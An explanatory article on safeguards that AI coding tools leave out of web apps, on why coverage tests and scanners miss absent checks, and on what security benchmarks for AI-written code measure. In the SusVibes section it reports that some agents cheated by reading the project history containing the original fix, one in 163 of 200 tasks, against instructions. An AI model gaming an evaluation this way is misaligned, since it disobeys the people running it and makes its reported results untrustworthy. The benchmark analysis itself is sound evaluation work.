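# Missing safeguards in AI-generated software and how to measure them

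## What a missing safeguard is

A safeguard is a part of a program meant to prevent or limit misuse, such as a permission check or a cap on login attempts. AI coding tools, which turn a description in ordinary language into a working program, often build what the user described but leave out safeguards the user never mentioned. The program runs just as well without them.

Suppose someone asks an AI for "a web app where people register, log in and keep their notes". The finished app needs at least four routes, a route being an address on the server together with the code that answers requests to it:

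- `/register` creates an account from a name and a password.
- `/login` checks the password and lets the user in.
- `/notes/17` shows note number 17.
- `/notes/17/delete` deletes it.

The person who asked for the app can try all four features in a browser and see that they work. The features would work just as well for that person if the app let every visitor read every note. Ordinary tests tend to miss a missing safeguard for much the same reason.

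People now often build such apps with a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to agents that start maintenance work on their own. At the second-highest level, the human no longer approves each step and sees only the outcome, such as a deployed app. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unread. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, introduced the term in February 2025. Many people now use it for any programming through natural language, but the original sense matters most for missing safeguards, because a user who never reads the code has little chance of noticing that a check is missing.

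### The safeguards of the notes app

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The login route does this once and then gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends back with every later request. If the code behind `/notes/17/delete` doesn't check for the token, anyone who guesses the address can delete the note without an account.

Access control, also called authorization, decides whether a user may do what they are trying to do. Suppose Ana owns note 17 and Ben owns note 18. Ana logs in, changes 17 to 18 in the address bar, and reads Ben's note. The application authenticated Ana but did not check whether she was allowed to read note 18. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of software weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists this fault as *CWE-862*, missing authorization. One example in the entry is a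 message board that rejects wrong passwords but then displays any private message the user requests by number. Comparing the message's addressee with the logged-in user would fix this. The entry also describes how such faults arise when a program written for one user is moved to a setting with many.

Row-level security puts the decision about Ben's note in the database, as rules for who may read or change each row. It matters most in apps where the browser connects directly to a hosted database. In such a notes app, a user with no special skill can open the browser's developer tools and request the whole table of notes without using the app's pages, and only the database's rules can keep the user from getting it.

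Rate limiting caps how many requests a client may make in a given time. Without it, an attacker can try thousands of passwords on the login route until one works. MITRE's *CWE-307* describes a January 2009 attack on Twitter, whose server did not limit login attempts. The attacker guessed a support staff member's password by trying a large number of common words, then used that account to reach an administration panel and, through it, 33 accounts belonging to celebrities and politicians.

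Without protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an app can accept requests that a user never meant to send. Ben is logged in to the notes app and opens an attacker's page in another tab. The page automatically submits a hidden form to `/notes/18/delete`. Ben's browser attaches his cookie, so the server accepts the login and deletes the note. A login check cannot prevent this because Ben is logged in. MITRE's *CWE-352* gives the example of a profile page that "may look protected since it checks for a valid session". The usual remedy is to put an unpredictable value in each genuine form and reject any submission that lacks it. The attacker's page cannot read that value, so it cannot supply it.

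Password hashing means storing a one-way scramble of each password instead of the password itself. If the notes app skips this, anyone who gets a copy of the database can read every password and try it on the same people's email accounts. Security headers are instructions the server sends with a page to make the browser stricter. One header stops other sites from loading the page inside a frame. Without it, an attacker can place an invisible copy of the notes page over a harmless-looking button, so that a victim who clicks the button actually clicks "delete". Another header restricts which scripts the browser will run, which limits the damage if someone saves a malicious script as a note.

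### Omission and commission

A sketch of the code behind `/notes/17` shows what kind of fault these absences are:

```
def read_note(number):
    user = require_login()
    note = db.query("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE id = ?", number)
    if note.owner != user:
        refuse()
    return note
```

The second line handles authentication, and the fourth and fifth handle access control. The question mark in the third line makes the database treat the visitor's input as plain data. If the programmer had pasted that input straight into the query, a visitor could have typed in database commands, which is called SQL injection. That would be an error of commission, a fault in code that is present, and a reviewer could point to the bad line.

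If the fourth and fifth lines are removed, every remaining line is still correct, but Ana can read Ben's note. This is an error of omission, which is the absence of code or configuration that should be there. A program can be well protected against other kinds of error and still have this one. In another of MITRE's examples, a function uses an injection-safe query to look up employee records but never checks whether the person asking is allowed to see them.

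The missing code is often very short. GÉANT's *Authentication & Authorization Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, a guidance page from the association of Europe's research and education networks, gives insecure and secure versions of an administration page. The insecure version is a three-line route that shows the page to anyone. The secure version adds a login requirement and a check that the user is an administrator. GÉANT attributes such gaps to AI models copying simplistic tutorials, but gives no measurements to support this.

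### Stated, implied and unmentioned safeguards

The person who asked for the notes app asked for some protection. The words "log in" state one safeguard outright. "Their notes" implies that only the owner should be able to read or delete a note, because a note that any stranger can open is hardly the writer's own. The request neither states nor implies a cap on login attempts, CSRF protection, security headers or password hashing, so these are unmentioned safeguards.

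An AI that leaves out a login the user asked for has failed to follow the request. If it builds the login but lets Ana read Ben's notes, it has followed the request literally but missed its plain meaning. Leaving out a cap on login attempts is harder to judge, because the user may not know that such caps exist. Whether the AI should have added one depends on what one expects of a competent programmer, and who decides that is a separate problem.

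The line between implied and unmentioned safeguards is also less clear than the example suggests. "Log in" arguably already implies the cap on guesses, because a login that someone can get past with an afternoon of guessing gives little protection. Nobody would read the request as asking for row-level security, but in an app whose browser code queries the database directly, it may be the only thing that keeps Ben's notes private. It therefore seems better to classify the protection wanted (only the owner reads a note), whichever mechanism provides it.

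### How the catalogues name absences

Five CWE entries cover most of the safeguards that can be missing from the notes app. MITRE labels each entry by how the weakness enters a design, and also publishes a yearly ranking of weaknesses, the Top 25.

| CWE entry | In the notes app | MITRE's label | Place in the 2025 Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306, missing authentication | A visitor without an account deletes a note | Omission | 21 |
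| 862, missing authorization | Ana reads Ben's note | Omission | 4 |
| 307, unrestricted login attempts | An attacker guesses passwords without end | Commission | Not listed |
| 352, CSRF | Another site makes Ben's browser delete a note | Realization (a fault in implementing a design) | 3 |
| 770, no limit on resources | One user fills the disk with notes | Omission | 25 |

The omission and commission labels are a poor guide to which safeguards are absent. MITRE labels CWE-307 as commission, but several of its examples are programs with no limit on login attempts, and in one of them MITRE calls the lack of a limit "this omission". Until February 2010 the entry was named "Failure to Restrict Excessive Authentication Attempts"; its present name begins with "Improper Restriction", which covers both an absent limit and a bad one. An evaluator who counted only the entries labelled as omissions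 would leave out unlimited password guessing and CSRF. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, which has 956 weaknesses according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), adds a field that may help in time. Missing authorization has the value "Missing" in that field, while the broader entry above it has "Improper".

The rankings come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition. It also lists CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, in 24th place. This is the more specific entry for Ana's trick with the address bar. Missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth in a year, and CSRF, missing authentication, CWE-639 and CWE-770 also rose. Some of these rises may be due to a change in method, since MITRE stopped merging weaknesses into a smaller set of entries before counting them for the 2025 list.

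The ranking measures something narrower than its title suggests. MITRE combines the number of CVE records (public records of vulnerabilities in particular products) that trace back to a weakness with the average severity of those records. For the 2025 edition, MITRE (2025) used 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. Unrestricted login attempts appear neither in the Top 25 nor among the next fifteen weaknesses, which are covered in MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025). Their absence is only weak evidence that programmers remember to limit login attempts, because a private notes app without a limit will seldom get a CVE record, however many such apps there are. Rank also doesn't follow actual attacks very closely. Missing authentication ranks only 21st but accounts for 11 entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, while the other four missing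 safeguards on the list account for none.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a second ranking with broader categories, the Top 10 risks to web applications. The 2025 edition kept broken access control in first place (OWASP, 2025). On average, 3.73% of the applications in its data had one or more of the 40 CWE weaknesses in that category. This figure counts both missing and faulty checks, so it doesn't measure how often checks are missing. The category includes CSRF, which its name doesn't suggest, but excludes missing authentication and unrestricted login attempts, which OWASP lists under authentication failures.

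### Safeguards that are half there

A safeguard is difficult to classify when it exists in the code but does nothing. For example, the AI might write a `check_owner` function, with a sensible comment above it, that no route calls. An evaluator who looks only for the function will record the safeguard as present, but Ana can still read Ben's note. The fault is an omission because the line that calls the function is missing.

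A safeguard is also missing when a program enforces a restriction only in the browser. MITRE's *CWE-770* describes a ticket site whose menu let a customer buy up to ten tickets while the server accepted any number. Similarly, the notes app might hide the delete button on other people's notes while its server deletes any note whose number it receives. Users can send the delete request without the button, so the server has to check whether they are allowed to delete the note.

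A safeguard that is connected but badly made is an error of commission. To slow down guessing, one program in the CWE-307 entry pauses before it checks each password. But MITRE points out that the program doesn't limit parallel connections, so an attacker can make many guesses at once and lose no time overall.

In the reverse case, the code lacks a safeguard but the running system has it. Many operators put a proxy in front of an app, a separate server that receives every request first and passes on the acceptable ones. If the proxy allows only five login attempts a minute, the notes app does not need its own cap. MITRE recommends using the access controls of the operating system and server environment, as well as the operating system's resource limits. Web frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which programmers build apps, may supply CSRF protection by default, in which case the AI does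 not need to write any. Some browsers now help too, by withholding cookies from many requests that originate on other sites.

This kind of protection does not move with the program. MITRE's *CWE-306*, the entry for missing authentication, warns that data can lose the protection of an internal network when an organisation moves it to the cloud. It also describes 86 cloud storage areas with data from American municipalities, which a researcher found in 2021 and could open without authentication. They held 1.6 million files, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences. The same code can thus be adequately protected on one server and unprotected on another, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to test the code alone or the code together with the place where it runs. When someone vibe-codes the notes app and puts it online with one click, the hosting service's defaults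 are the only protection outside the code, and that person may not know what they are.

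## Why ordinary tests and scanners overlook missing code

Programmers usually check a program by running tests and scanning its source code for known mistakes. Both methods are good at finding mistakes in existing code, but they can miss a check that was never written. For example, if the route that shows a note never compares the note's owner with the logged-in user, both methods can report no problems even though one user can read another's notes.

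### A faulty route with full coverage

This is the route from the notes app without its ownership check:

```
def read_note(number):
    user = require_login()
    note = db.query("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE id = ?", number)
    return note
```

A programmer might write two tests for it. Note 17 is Ana's shopping list.

```
def test_owner_can_read():
    log_in("ana")
    assert "milk" in get("/notes/17")

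def test_visitor_is_refused():
    log_out()
    assert refused(get("/notes/17"))
```

The route passes both tests. Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites* (Marick, Bach and Kaner, 2000) describes several versions of this measure. Line coverage records which statements the tests executed, and the stricter branch coverage records which way each decision went. The two tests execute all three lines in the body of the route. The only decision is inside `require_login`, and the tests take it both ways, because Ana gets in and the visitor does not. Line and branch coverage are therefore both 100%.

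Only a test with two users exposes the fault. Note 18 belongs to Ben:

```
def test_other_user_is_refused():
    log_in("ana")
    assert refused(get("/notes/18"))
```

This test fails because the server sends Ana the note. But it runs only lines that the first test already ran, so it doesn't increase coverage.

Restoring the ownership check lowers the coverage score. The first two tests run only four of the route's five lines, because neither triggers the call to `refuse()`. They also cover only one of the check's two branches. A coverage report on the safe program would point to the line that never ran, which might prompt the programmer to write the third test, while a report on the unsafe program would show full coverage.

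Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008), a short guide for programmers, shows the same effect outside security. In its example, a function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success, but the code that calls it handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success give 100% coverage, so a test for the recoverable error looks redundant, but only that test exposes the bug. In *Classic Testing Mistakes*, Marick (1997) warns against deleting tests just because they add no coverage, and notes that coverage doesn't measure how well testers would have exercised "needed code that was left out of the program."

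A test that sends Ana's request for note 18 will find the fault only if it checks that the server refuses. The server replies with an ordinary page containing a note, so a test that looked only for crashes or error messages would pass. Marick thinks testers seldom write this kind of check. In his example, a tester adds a second child to one patient's record in a health care database. Almost every tester would check that the patient now has two children, but relatively few would check that nobody else in the database has gained one.

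### Paths that nobody wrote

A stricter coverage measure sometimes reveals a bug that a looser one misses. The computer scientist John Regehr gives the example of a function that runs a faulty instruction only when a certain variable is zero. Calling the function with any other value counts as covering the function, though the faulty instruction never runs. Measuring coverage of every statement would show that the instruction was not tested, but only because the instruction is there in the code. In the notes app the problem is missing code, so there is no uncovered statement for a stricter measure to reveal.

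Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. The proof depends on two properties of the criterion used to choose the tests (for example, "execute every line and branch"). A criterion is reliable if the sets of tests that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one set that satisfies it fails. If a criterion has both properties and one set that satisfies it passes, then every such set passes, so the program has no errors.

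For the faulty notes route, "execute every line and branch" is valid but not reliable. Tests can satisfy this criterion by having Ana ask for either note, but they fail if she asks for note 18 and pass if she asks for note 17. Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example why it isn't enough to test every statement, every decision or even every path through a program.

Path-based testing can miss absent code because it derives its tests from the code that exists. The tester groups all possible requests by the route they follow through the code, then tries at least one from each group. This is reliable only if the program handles all the requests in a group correctly or all of them incorrectly. In the faulty program, which lacks an ownership check, Ana's request for her own note and her request for Ben's note follow the same path. The check would have put them in different groups, but without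 it the tester has no reason to try both, though they might still try Ben's note by luck.

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no mechanical procedure for choosing tests can guarantee that they will reveal an error in every program that has one. This limit applies to faulty code as well as missing code, but a tester who works through the code will at least execute a faulty line and may see it fail.

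Knowing what the program should do would help, but that knowledge can also be incomplete. In *Faults of Omission*, Marick (2000) distinguishes between coding, design and requirements omissions. If the plan for the notes app includes an ownership check and the programmer forgets to write it, comparing the code with the plan will reveal the gap. But if the plan never mentions a cap on login attempts, code without one can still match the plan. Unmentioned safeguards are requirements omissions, so a test derived from the user's request will miss them too.

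Omissions seem to make up a large share of ordinary bugs, though the figures are rough. In a blog post, Cook (2010) quotes an estimate by software engineering writer Robert Glass that about 35% of defects come from missing logic paths and another 40% from unusual combinations of paths. Cook counts both as omissions, for a total of 75%. That is probably too high, since a program can mishandle a combination of paths without missing any code. A reader who had surveyed many classifications of errors replied that 75% was on the high side and that the share depends heavily on context.

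According to Cook's post and the discussion below it, programmers who write the code first tend to use it as a to-do list for the tests, and they are unlikely to think of a case while testing if they missed it while programming. Writing the tests first may help, because it is easier to consider what could go wrong before having to build anything. Cook also suggests having different people write the code and the tests. When a vibe coder asks one coding agent to build the notes app and then test it, the code comes first and the same agent writes both.

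### Omissions in a controlled experiment

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, measured how well three ways of checking a program find omissions. The experiment was also published in a journal (Basili and Selby, 1987). Its 74 participants were 42 students in an upper-level course at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Participants looked for faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a program that maintained a database of references. The programs had 10 faults of omission and 24 of commission. The original programmers had made many of these faults, and the researchers had added others.

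Each participant checked three programs, using a different technique on each. Code readers worked out what each part of the program did by reading the source code, without running it, then compared the result with the specification, a written description of what the program should do. Functional testers based their tests on the specification and did not see the code. Structural testers based their tests on the code and tried to execute every statement. They received the specification only after they had finished running the program, to judge its output.

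| Technique | Basis for the work | Omissions found | Errors of commission found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Specification and code | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| Functional testing | Specification | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Structural testing | Code, with the specification afterwards | 39.2% | 44.3% |

Structural testing was significantly worse at finding omissions than code reading or functional testing (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other. Among participants using structural testing, 44% found no omissions in a program they tested. Structural testing was also worse at finding errors of commission, but by about ten percentage points, compared with 17 to 22 points for omissions. So perhaps half of its shortfall on omissions comes from a general weakness of the technique, and the rest is what the theory would predict.

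Low coverage doesn't explain the result. Among the professionals, functional and structural testers executed 97% of the statements on average, with no significant difference between the two groups, and coverage did not correlate with the number of faults a tester found. The structural testers had the specification when they judged the output, which helps explain their 39%. Without it, they would presumably have found fewer omissions.

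Even the better techniques missed around four in ten omissions. Participants noticed only 70% of the faults that the program's output revealed during testing. On average, the professionals believed they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%.

These results come from small programs with only ten omissions in total, none of them a web safeguard. Two of the omissions do resemble missing safeguards. The database program did not check that each reference had a unique key, although the specification said that keys were unique. It also never checked whether it had room for another reference, a limit the specification didn't mention. Basili and Selby grouped this second fault with two others that concern data handling. Participants found about a quarter of the faults in that group, compared with half of all faults. Three faults are too few to settle anything, but the low figure is what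 we would expect if testers seldom look for protections that the specification leaves out.

### What a scanner can match

A source code scanner reads a program without running it. The simplest scanners use rules that describe patterns, such as a password written directly into the code or a call to an outdated password-hashing function, and report each match.

Data-flow scanners follow information through the program. Their rules describe three things:

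- A source is a place where data from outside enters, such as the note number in the address bar.
- A sink is an operation where such data could do harm, such as the text of a database command.
- A sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe, such as passing the number separately through the question mark in the query.

The scanner traces the data through assignments and function calls. If it finds a path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on the way, it reports the path. Suppose the notes app contained this line:

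```
note = db.query("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE id = " + number)
```

The program takes the number from the address bar, inserts it into the text of the command and sends the command straight to the database. The scanner would report an SQL injection and could show the programmer each of these steps.

The scanner reports no findings for the route, with or without the ownership check. The note number goes into the query safely, and the note then travels from the database to the browser of a logged-in user, which is what the route is for. There is no dangerous sink on the way. The unprotected administration page in GÉANT's guidance raises a similar problem, because its three lines have the same form as those of any public page.

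Data-flow scanners can detect missing code. To report SQL injection, the scanner looks for a path from source to sink that lacks a sanitizer. Someone could write a similar rule for the notes app, with the table of notes as the source, the reply to the browser as the sink, and the comparison of `note.owner` with `user` as the sanitizer. The same scanner would then find the fault.

To write a scanner rule that flags code for returning a note without checking its owner, someone would have to know that notes are private, that the `owner` field decides who may read them, and that the app has no sharing feature. The rule would be wrong for a blog, where everyone should be able to read every post, or for a notes app in which Ana can share her shopping list with Ben. A general-purpose scanner can apply the same SQL injection rule to every program because no program should let visitors write its database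 commands, but it can't do this for ownership because who may read what differs from one program to the next.

### Absences with a fixed form

Some missing safeguards are easy for a scanner to find. The code that sends Ana's browser its login cookie can set several flags on the cookie. The `HttpOnly` flag stops scripts on the page from reading the cookie, and the `Secure` flag tells the browser to send it only over an encrypted connection. If the programmer leaves these out, the call might look like this:

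```
set_cookie("session", token)
```

A scanner can find every call to `set_cookie` and report those that lack the security flags. This works because the call itself is present, which gives the scanner a place to check, and because the missing flags have the same names in every program that uses the same framework.

Missing security headers are even easier to detect. A scanner can request one page from the running app and compare the headers in the reply with a standard list. This check doesn't depend on what the app is for. It also detects headers that a proxy adds, which a scan of the source code would wrongly report as missing. However, a header can be present but so permissive that it restricts nothing.

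A missing login check is harder for a scanner to detect than a missing header, but easier than a missing ownership check. A scanner could report every route that does not call `require_login`. On a notes app with no faults, this rule would raise two false alarms, for `/register` and `/login`, which have to be open to people who aren't logged in. A person could dismiss both in a few seconds. In an app with hundreds of routes, someone would need a list of the pages that should be public, and the code alone doesn't show which pages those are.

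This unevenness affects any scanner-based count of missing safeguards, including scanner-based benchmark scores for AI-written code. Scanners report most missing cookie flags and headers but hardly any missing ownership checks, so an app that lacks three headers can look worse than one that shows every note to every user.

To detect missing code, a tester or tool needs an expectation that comes from outside the code under inspection. The functional testers in Basili and Selby's experiment had a specification, and a header scanner has a standard list of headers. Tools that infer a missing check from similar code rely on other parts of the program, so they help only if those parts have the check. Marick, Bach and Kaner describe a method that needs no special tool. The tester highlights every sentence in the user documentation that has a test, and each unmarked sentence needs a justification.

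In the original request for the notes app, the highlighter would mark "their notes", which would lead to the test in which Ana asks for Ben's note. But no sentence in the request would lead to a test of the cap on login attempts.

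## What security benchmarks for AI code count

A benchmark gives every AI model the same tasks and scores the results the same way. Designers of a security benchmark usually start from a known weakness, often a CWE entry, and set a task in which it could easily arise. A model writes the code, and the designers judge it with an oracle, which is whatever they use to determine the right outcome. The oracle may be a scanner, a test that runs the code on a prepared input, or an exploit, which is a small program that attacks the finished application. For the notes app, the oracle could be the test in which Ana requests Ben's note.

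A benchmark can therefore supply the outside expectation that ordinary tests lack, but only for the weaknesses it lists, and only if the prompt doesn't tell the model which safeguards to include.

### Scoring snippets with a scanner

The best-known early study is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce and colleagues (2021). They gave partly written programs to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. The tasks covered 18 CWE types, and each needed about 20 lines in a single file, according to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the completed programs worked.

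The 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 replication by Majdinasab and colleagues found weaknesses in about 27% of Copilot's code. Neither number measures how often weaknesses occur in everyday programming, because the researchers chose situations where a weakness was likely.

Many later benchmarks also relied on scanners, and *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found serious errors in their scores. The scanner in one of them, CyberSecEval, flagged only 562 of the benchmark's own 1,916 examples of vulnerable code, partly because many were incomplete fragments. In another benchmark, a scanner rule for detecting faulty checks of web addresses caught two insecure programs but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it flagged a secure one.

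Scanners do report some missing safeguards. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues had five models complete ten partly written web programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The models produced 2,000 programs before the researchers tried to improve the results. The researchers looked for weaknesses using the scanner CodeQL, a script for some weaknesses in Go, and manual checks. Missing rate limiting made up 18.6% of the weaknesses they found in JavaScript. In one example, GPT-4.1 wrote a login route that compares passwords securely but accepts any number of guesses.

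The researchers don't list missing rate limiting among the common findings for the other three languages. It's unlikely that the models capped requests in Python, Java and Go and left the cap out only in JavaScript. A Go program printed in the paper has a login route with no visible cap, yet the researchers marked it only for missing authentication. The difference probably comes from the scanner's rules for each language. If so, those rules also distort the comparison between languages, in which JavaScript came out worst.

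### Running the code

Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid these errors, so their benchmark, CWEval, tests code by running it and checking what happens. It has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWE types. Each task is to write one function, which is then run against ordinary tests and security tests. A security test might check whether a hostile input makes the function run past a time limit, or whether an attempted SQL injection changes stored data. The designers also wrote a secure and an insecure solution to each task. Both pass the ordinary tests, but only the secure one passes the security tests, which shows that the weakness is avoidable and that the tests can detect it. On a first attempt, GPT-4o wrote working code 80.8% of the time and code that was both working and secure 50.2% of the time.

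*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) still used the benchmark, partly because code fails only if it behaves insecurely under attack, regardless of how it looks. Code with a missing check therefore fails in the same way as code with a faulty one. However, each task asks for a single function with few outside dependencies, which leaves little room for accounts, sessions or a login page, so most of the notes app's safeguards don't apply.

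BaxBench, by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), is closer to the notes app. It tests whether models can write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios, including a login page, a shopping cart and a store for secrets, with each of 14 web frameworks. Security experts wrote exploits for each scenario, which can be run against any solution because they send requests to the running app. Some also inspect its database for poorly stored passwords. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working backends, about 60%, while o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and resisted the exploits, 35%. For each model, the exploits broke around half of the working programs.

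CWEval and BaxBench calculate their scores in the same way. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task are both correct and secure, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that succeeds in two of ten attempts scores 20% for *k* = 1 but 78% for *k* = 5. The first figure is more relevant to vibe coding, since someone who doesn't read the code can't pick out the one secure version among five.

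SecureVibeBench, by Chen and colleagues, gives coding agents tasks in which human programmers once introduced a vulnerability. The researchers traced recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects back to the changes that introduced them, and confirmed each one by running an attack program on the versions before and after the change. This strict procedure reduced 4,993 vulnerabilities to 105 tasks. For each task, the agent gets the earlier version and a description of what the human was trying to add. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent, software that lets a model inspect and edit a project. It produced correct code for 46.7% of the tasks, and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%.

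All the tasks concern memory safety errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. Missing code, such as a forgotten length check, can also cause these errors, but a tool that monitors memory can detect them without information about the program's purpose. When Ana reads Ben's note, there is no such error to detect.

### SusVibes

SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. The version they published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes how they built a task:

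1. They find a change that fixed a recorded vulnerability and also changed the project's tests.
2. They go back to the version just before the fix and have an AI agent delete the whole feature that contained the vulnerability.
3. Another agent writes a request for the missing feature, with instructions not to mention security.
4. The tests that came with the fix become the security tests, and the project's older tests check whether the feature works.

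The vulnerable version has to pass the older tests and fail the security tests, while the fixed version has to pass both. The researchers started with about 20,000 records and got usable tasks from 200 of them. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept other secure solutions, revised many of the tests, and kept 186 tasks. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. A reference solution changes 175 lines on average, and the security fix accounts for about 30 of these.

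Zhao and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of four models and three agent frameworks, with one attempt at each task. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, 57.0%, but 79.3% of those failed a security test, so only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, 12.9%, though only 37.1% of its solutions worked.

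All the agents had received a general reminder to follow security best practices. The researchers then gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet stronger hints. In one condition, the agent first selected potentially relevant weaknesses from the benchmark's list. In the other, the researchers specified which weakness the task was about.

| Instruction | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
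|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22 tasks) |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% (93 tasks) | 14.5% (27 tasks) |
| Agent learns the actual weakness | 55.4% (103 tasks) | 15.1% (28 tasks) |

Even when the agent was told which weakness to avoid, it solved only six more tasks securely. When it had to identify the weaknesses itself, it named about seven per task and often missed the right one. Some of the gain may be chance. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, reran the same agent and model on an older, 200-task version of SusVibes and got a secure score of 7.5%, compared with the 10.5% originally reported. That three-point difference is about as large as the effect of the best hint.

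Compagna's company, the software-security vendor Endor Labs, also tested newer models on the older version. As of April 15, 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 had the highest secure score, 17.3%. The Cursor agent with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.4% of the tasks but secure code for only 7.8%. Agents had become much better at building features, but the security of their code had improved little.

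Some agents also cheated by using the project's history, which contained the original fix and was available in the older version of SusVibes. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks, although Compagna's team had told agents not to. Endor Labs excludes such solutions from its scores, and the conference version of SusVibes removes the history.

Several stronger models have come out since April. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), published in October, has the most recent results. The best of six leading agents wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25% of the benchmark's 450 tasks, which are based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks are different, so this can't be read as an improvement on 17.3%, but the gap between working code and secure code clearly remains.

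### Do benchmarks miss missing safeguards?

The table shows whether each benchmark's list includes CWE entries for the kinds of safeguards missing from the notes app, and whether its prompts mention those safeguards.

| Benchmark | Weakness types | Entries for missing safeguards | Is the safeguard in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | 10 | 306 (missing authentication) | Apparently yes, for 306 |
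| CWEval, by Peng and colleagues | 31, which the paper does not list | Unknown | No, but some prompts say that an input comes from a user |
| BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues | 13 | None specifically, but 284 (improper access control) and 400 (uncontrolled resource use) can include them | Usually not, but some app descriptions contain words such as "login" or "secure" |
| SecureVibeBench, by Chen and colleagues | 11, for memory safety | None for logins or permissions | No |
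| SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues | 79 | 306, 352 (CSRF), 639 (changing a key to reach someone else's data), 770 (no limit on resources) | Not in the written request, but agents get a general reminder |

None of the lists with known entries includes CWE-307 (unrestricted login attempts) or CWE-862 (missing authorization), although CWE-862 ranks fourth in MITRE's Top 25. SusVibes includes several related entries on authorization, so some of its tasks may involve a missing permission check. But its 186 tasks cover 79 types, which leaves only two or three tasks per type on average, too few for a reliable score on any one safeguard.

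These benchmarks detect more missing checks than the names in their lists indicate, because a weakness with another name can also come from a missing check. In one SusVibes task, an agent had to restore the code that keeps a web application's users logged in. Its code stored the maximum age of a session and the time the session began but never compared them, so an attacker with an old login cookie could use it indefinitely. In another task, an agent wrote code that turns text into links in Wagtail, a system for editing websites. The agent left out a call to the function that rejects dangerous addresses, so an editor could plant a link that runs a script in an administrator's browser. SusVibes classes this kind of attack as injection, even though the missing call made it possible.

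Benchmarks that score snippets with a scanner generally miss absent safeguards, though there are exceptions, such as missing rate limiting in JavaScript. This is much less true of benchmarks that run the code, because an exploit that logs in as Ana and requests Ben's note will succeed whether the ownership check is missing or broken. To catch a missing check, the benchmark must include such an exploit and a task that gives the model a realistic opportunity to omit the check.

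### Tasks built around one weakness

In SusVibes, 91.9% of tasks carry a single CWE label. Each task's security tests come from one historical fix, so they will usually miss any other safeguard the agent leaves out. An agent could restore a password-checking function without the original fault, omit another safeguard, and still count as secure.

Chen and colleagues also ran a scanner, Semgrep, on the agents' code to look for unexpected faults. They labelled its findings "suspicious" because scanners raise so many false alarms. When they examined 120 flagged programs by hand, 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% had no vulnerability. Scanners can catch some unexpected faults, but they seldom catch a missing ownership check.

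BaxBench starts from an application and lists weaknesses it could have, with an average of 3.3 types per scenario. But the list for its login scenario contains only SQL injection, poorly protected credentials, incorrect authorization and mishandled errors. It omits repeated password guessing, so an app that allows unlimited guesses can still count as secure. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that their secure scores are upper bounds, since an app may have weaknesses that none of their exploits cover.

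### Prompts that give the safeguard away

One scenario in the study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues concerns CWE-306, missing authentication. They found that this weakness was rare in all four languages, and the only case they report is a Go program written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. This result is not encouraging, because the models did not decide on their own that a page needed a login check.

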